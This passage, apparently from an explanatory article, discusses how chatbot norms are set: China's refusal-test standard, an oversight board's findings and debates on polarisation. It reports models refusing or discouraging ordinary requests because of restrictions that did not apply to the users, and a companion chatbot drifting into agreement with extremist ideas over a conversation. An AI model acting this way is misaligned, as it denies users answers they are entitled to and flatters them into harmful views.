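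China's rules are much broader. Since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies are to test their models with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The authorities thus recognise over-refusal as a fault, although they also decide which questions should be answered.

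The Chinese rules do not apply to services offered only abroad, but the Oversight Board fears that base models could carry one state's restrictions into products used worldwide. When its testers in Australia asked for opinions, models were more likely to produce advice against protesting if the government in question restricted speech, and the answers often mentioned danger or legal risk. The testers faced no such danger, though the advice may be sensible for someone in Riyadh. Some models also produced answers citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then produced criticism of the leaders of freer countries.

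The Board recommends that companies publish the demands they receive from governments and tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. Leibo and colleagues similarly want developers to disclose the norms they deliberately build in. Disclosure would leave a restriction in place, but users who knew about it could look elsewhere for an answer.

### Division and imposition

Some fear that separate versions will deepen divisions between groups, and research on social media gives this some support. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people who mostly see like-minded sources are more polarised, but also experiments in which showing people opposing views had no effect or made them more partisan. People may therefore choose like-minded sources partly because they are already polarised, rather than becoming polarised by them. The experiments also suggest that giving everyone the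 same balanced chatbot would not necessarily bring people together.

Leibo and colleagues offer another reason for doubt. A slanted social media feed makes it look as if all of a user's friends agree, while users can't learn what their friends think from a chatbot and may dismiss it as a company's representative. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but much less so about the chatbots Leibo and colleagues propose, because users can learn what their friends think from a chatbot their community has trained on its members' approval.

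Dukić and colleagues add that in a private conversation nobody else is present to disagree. In their tests, the mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Nomi, a companion chatbot, sometimes rejected an extremist idea at first but adopted it by the tenth exchange. But researchers wrote the users' messages, so the tests can't show that any real person became more extreme.

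The opposite fear is that one central standard will impose some people's values on everyone. Leibo and colleagues argue that some groups lose out in every decision about a shared system, and that a society has to keep those groups from feeling alienated. The models' secular leanings and their reluctance to criticise certain rulers suggest that a central standard already imposes values to some degree. A single standard also gives great power to whoever can change it, whether a government, an owner or an employee with access to the system prompt. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that even well-meant guidance becomes paternalistic if a company hides its values in the system and steers users towards them. They would let people choose between a chatbot that holds them to their own long-term goals and one that does what they ask.

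Both fears are reasonable, but the first may be less serious if each person uses several versions. Leibo and colleagues borrow Michael Walzer's idea that people with several identities find it easier to understand those they disagree with. Someone who uses different chatbots at work, at church and at a football club would meet different norms every day. Someone who takes every question to a single companion that shares their opinions wouldn't encounter that variety, even if millions of other people used the same app.
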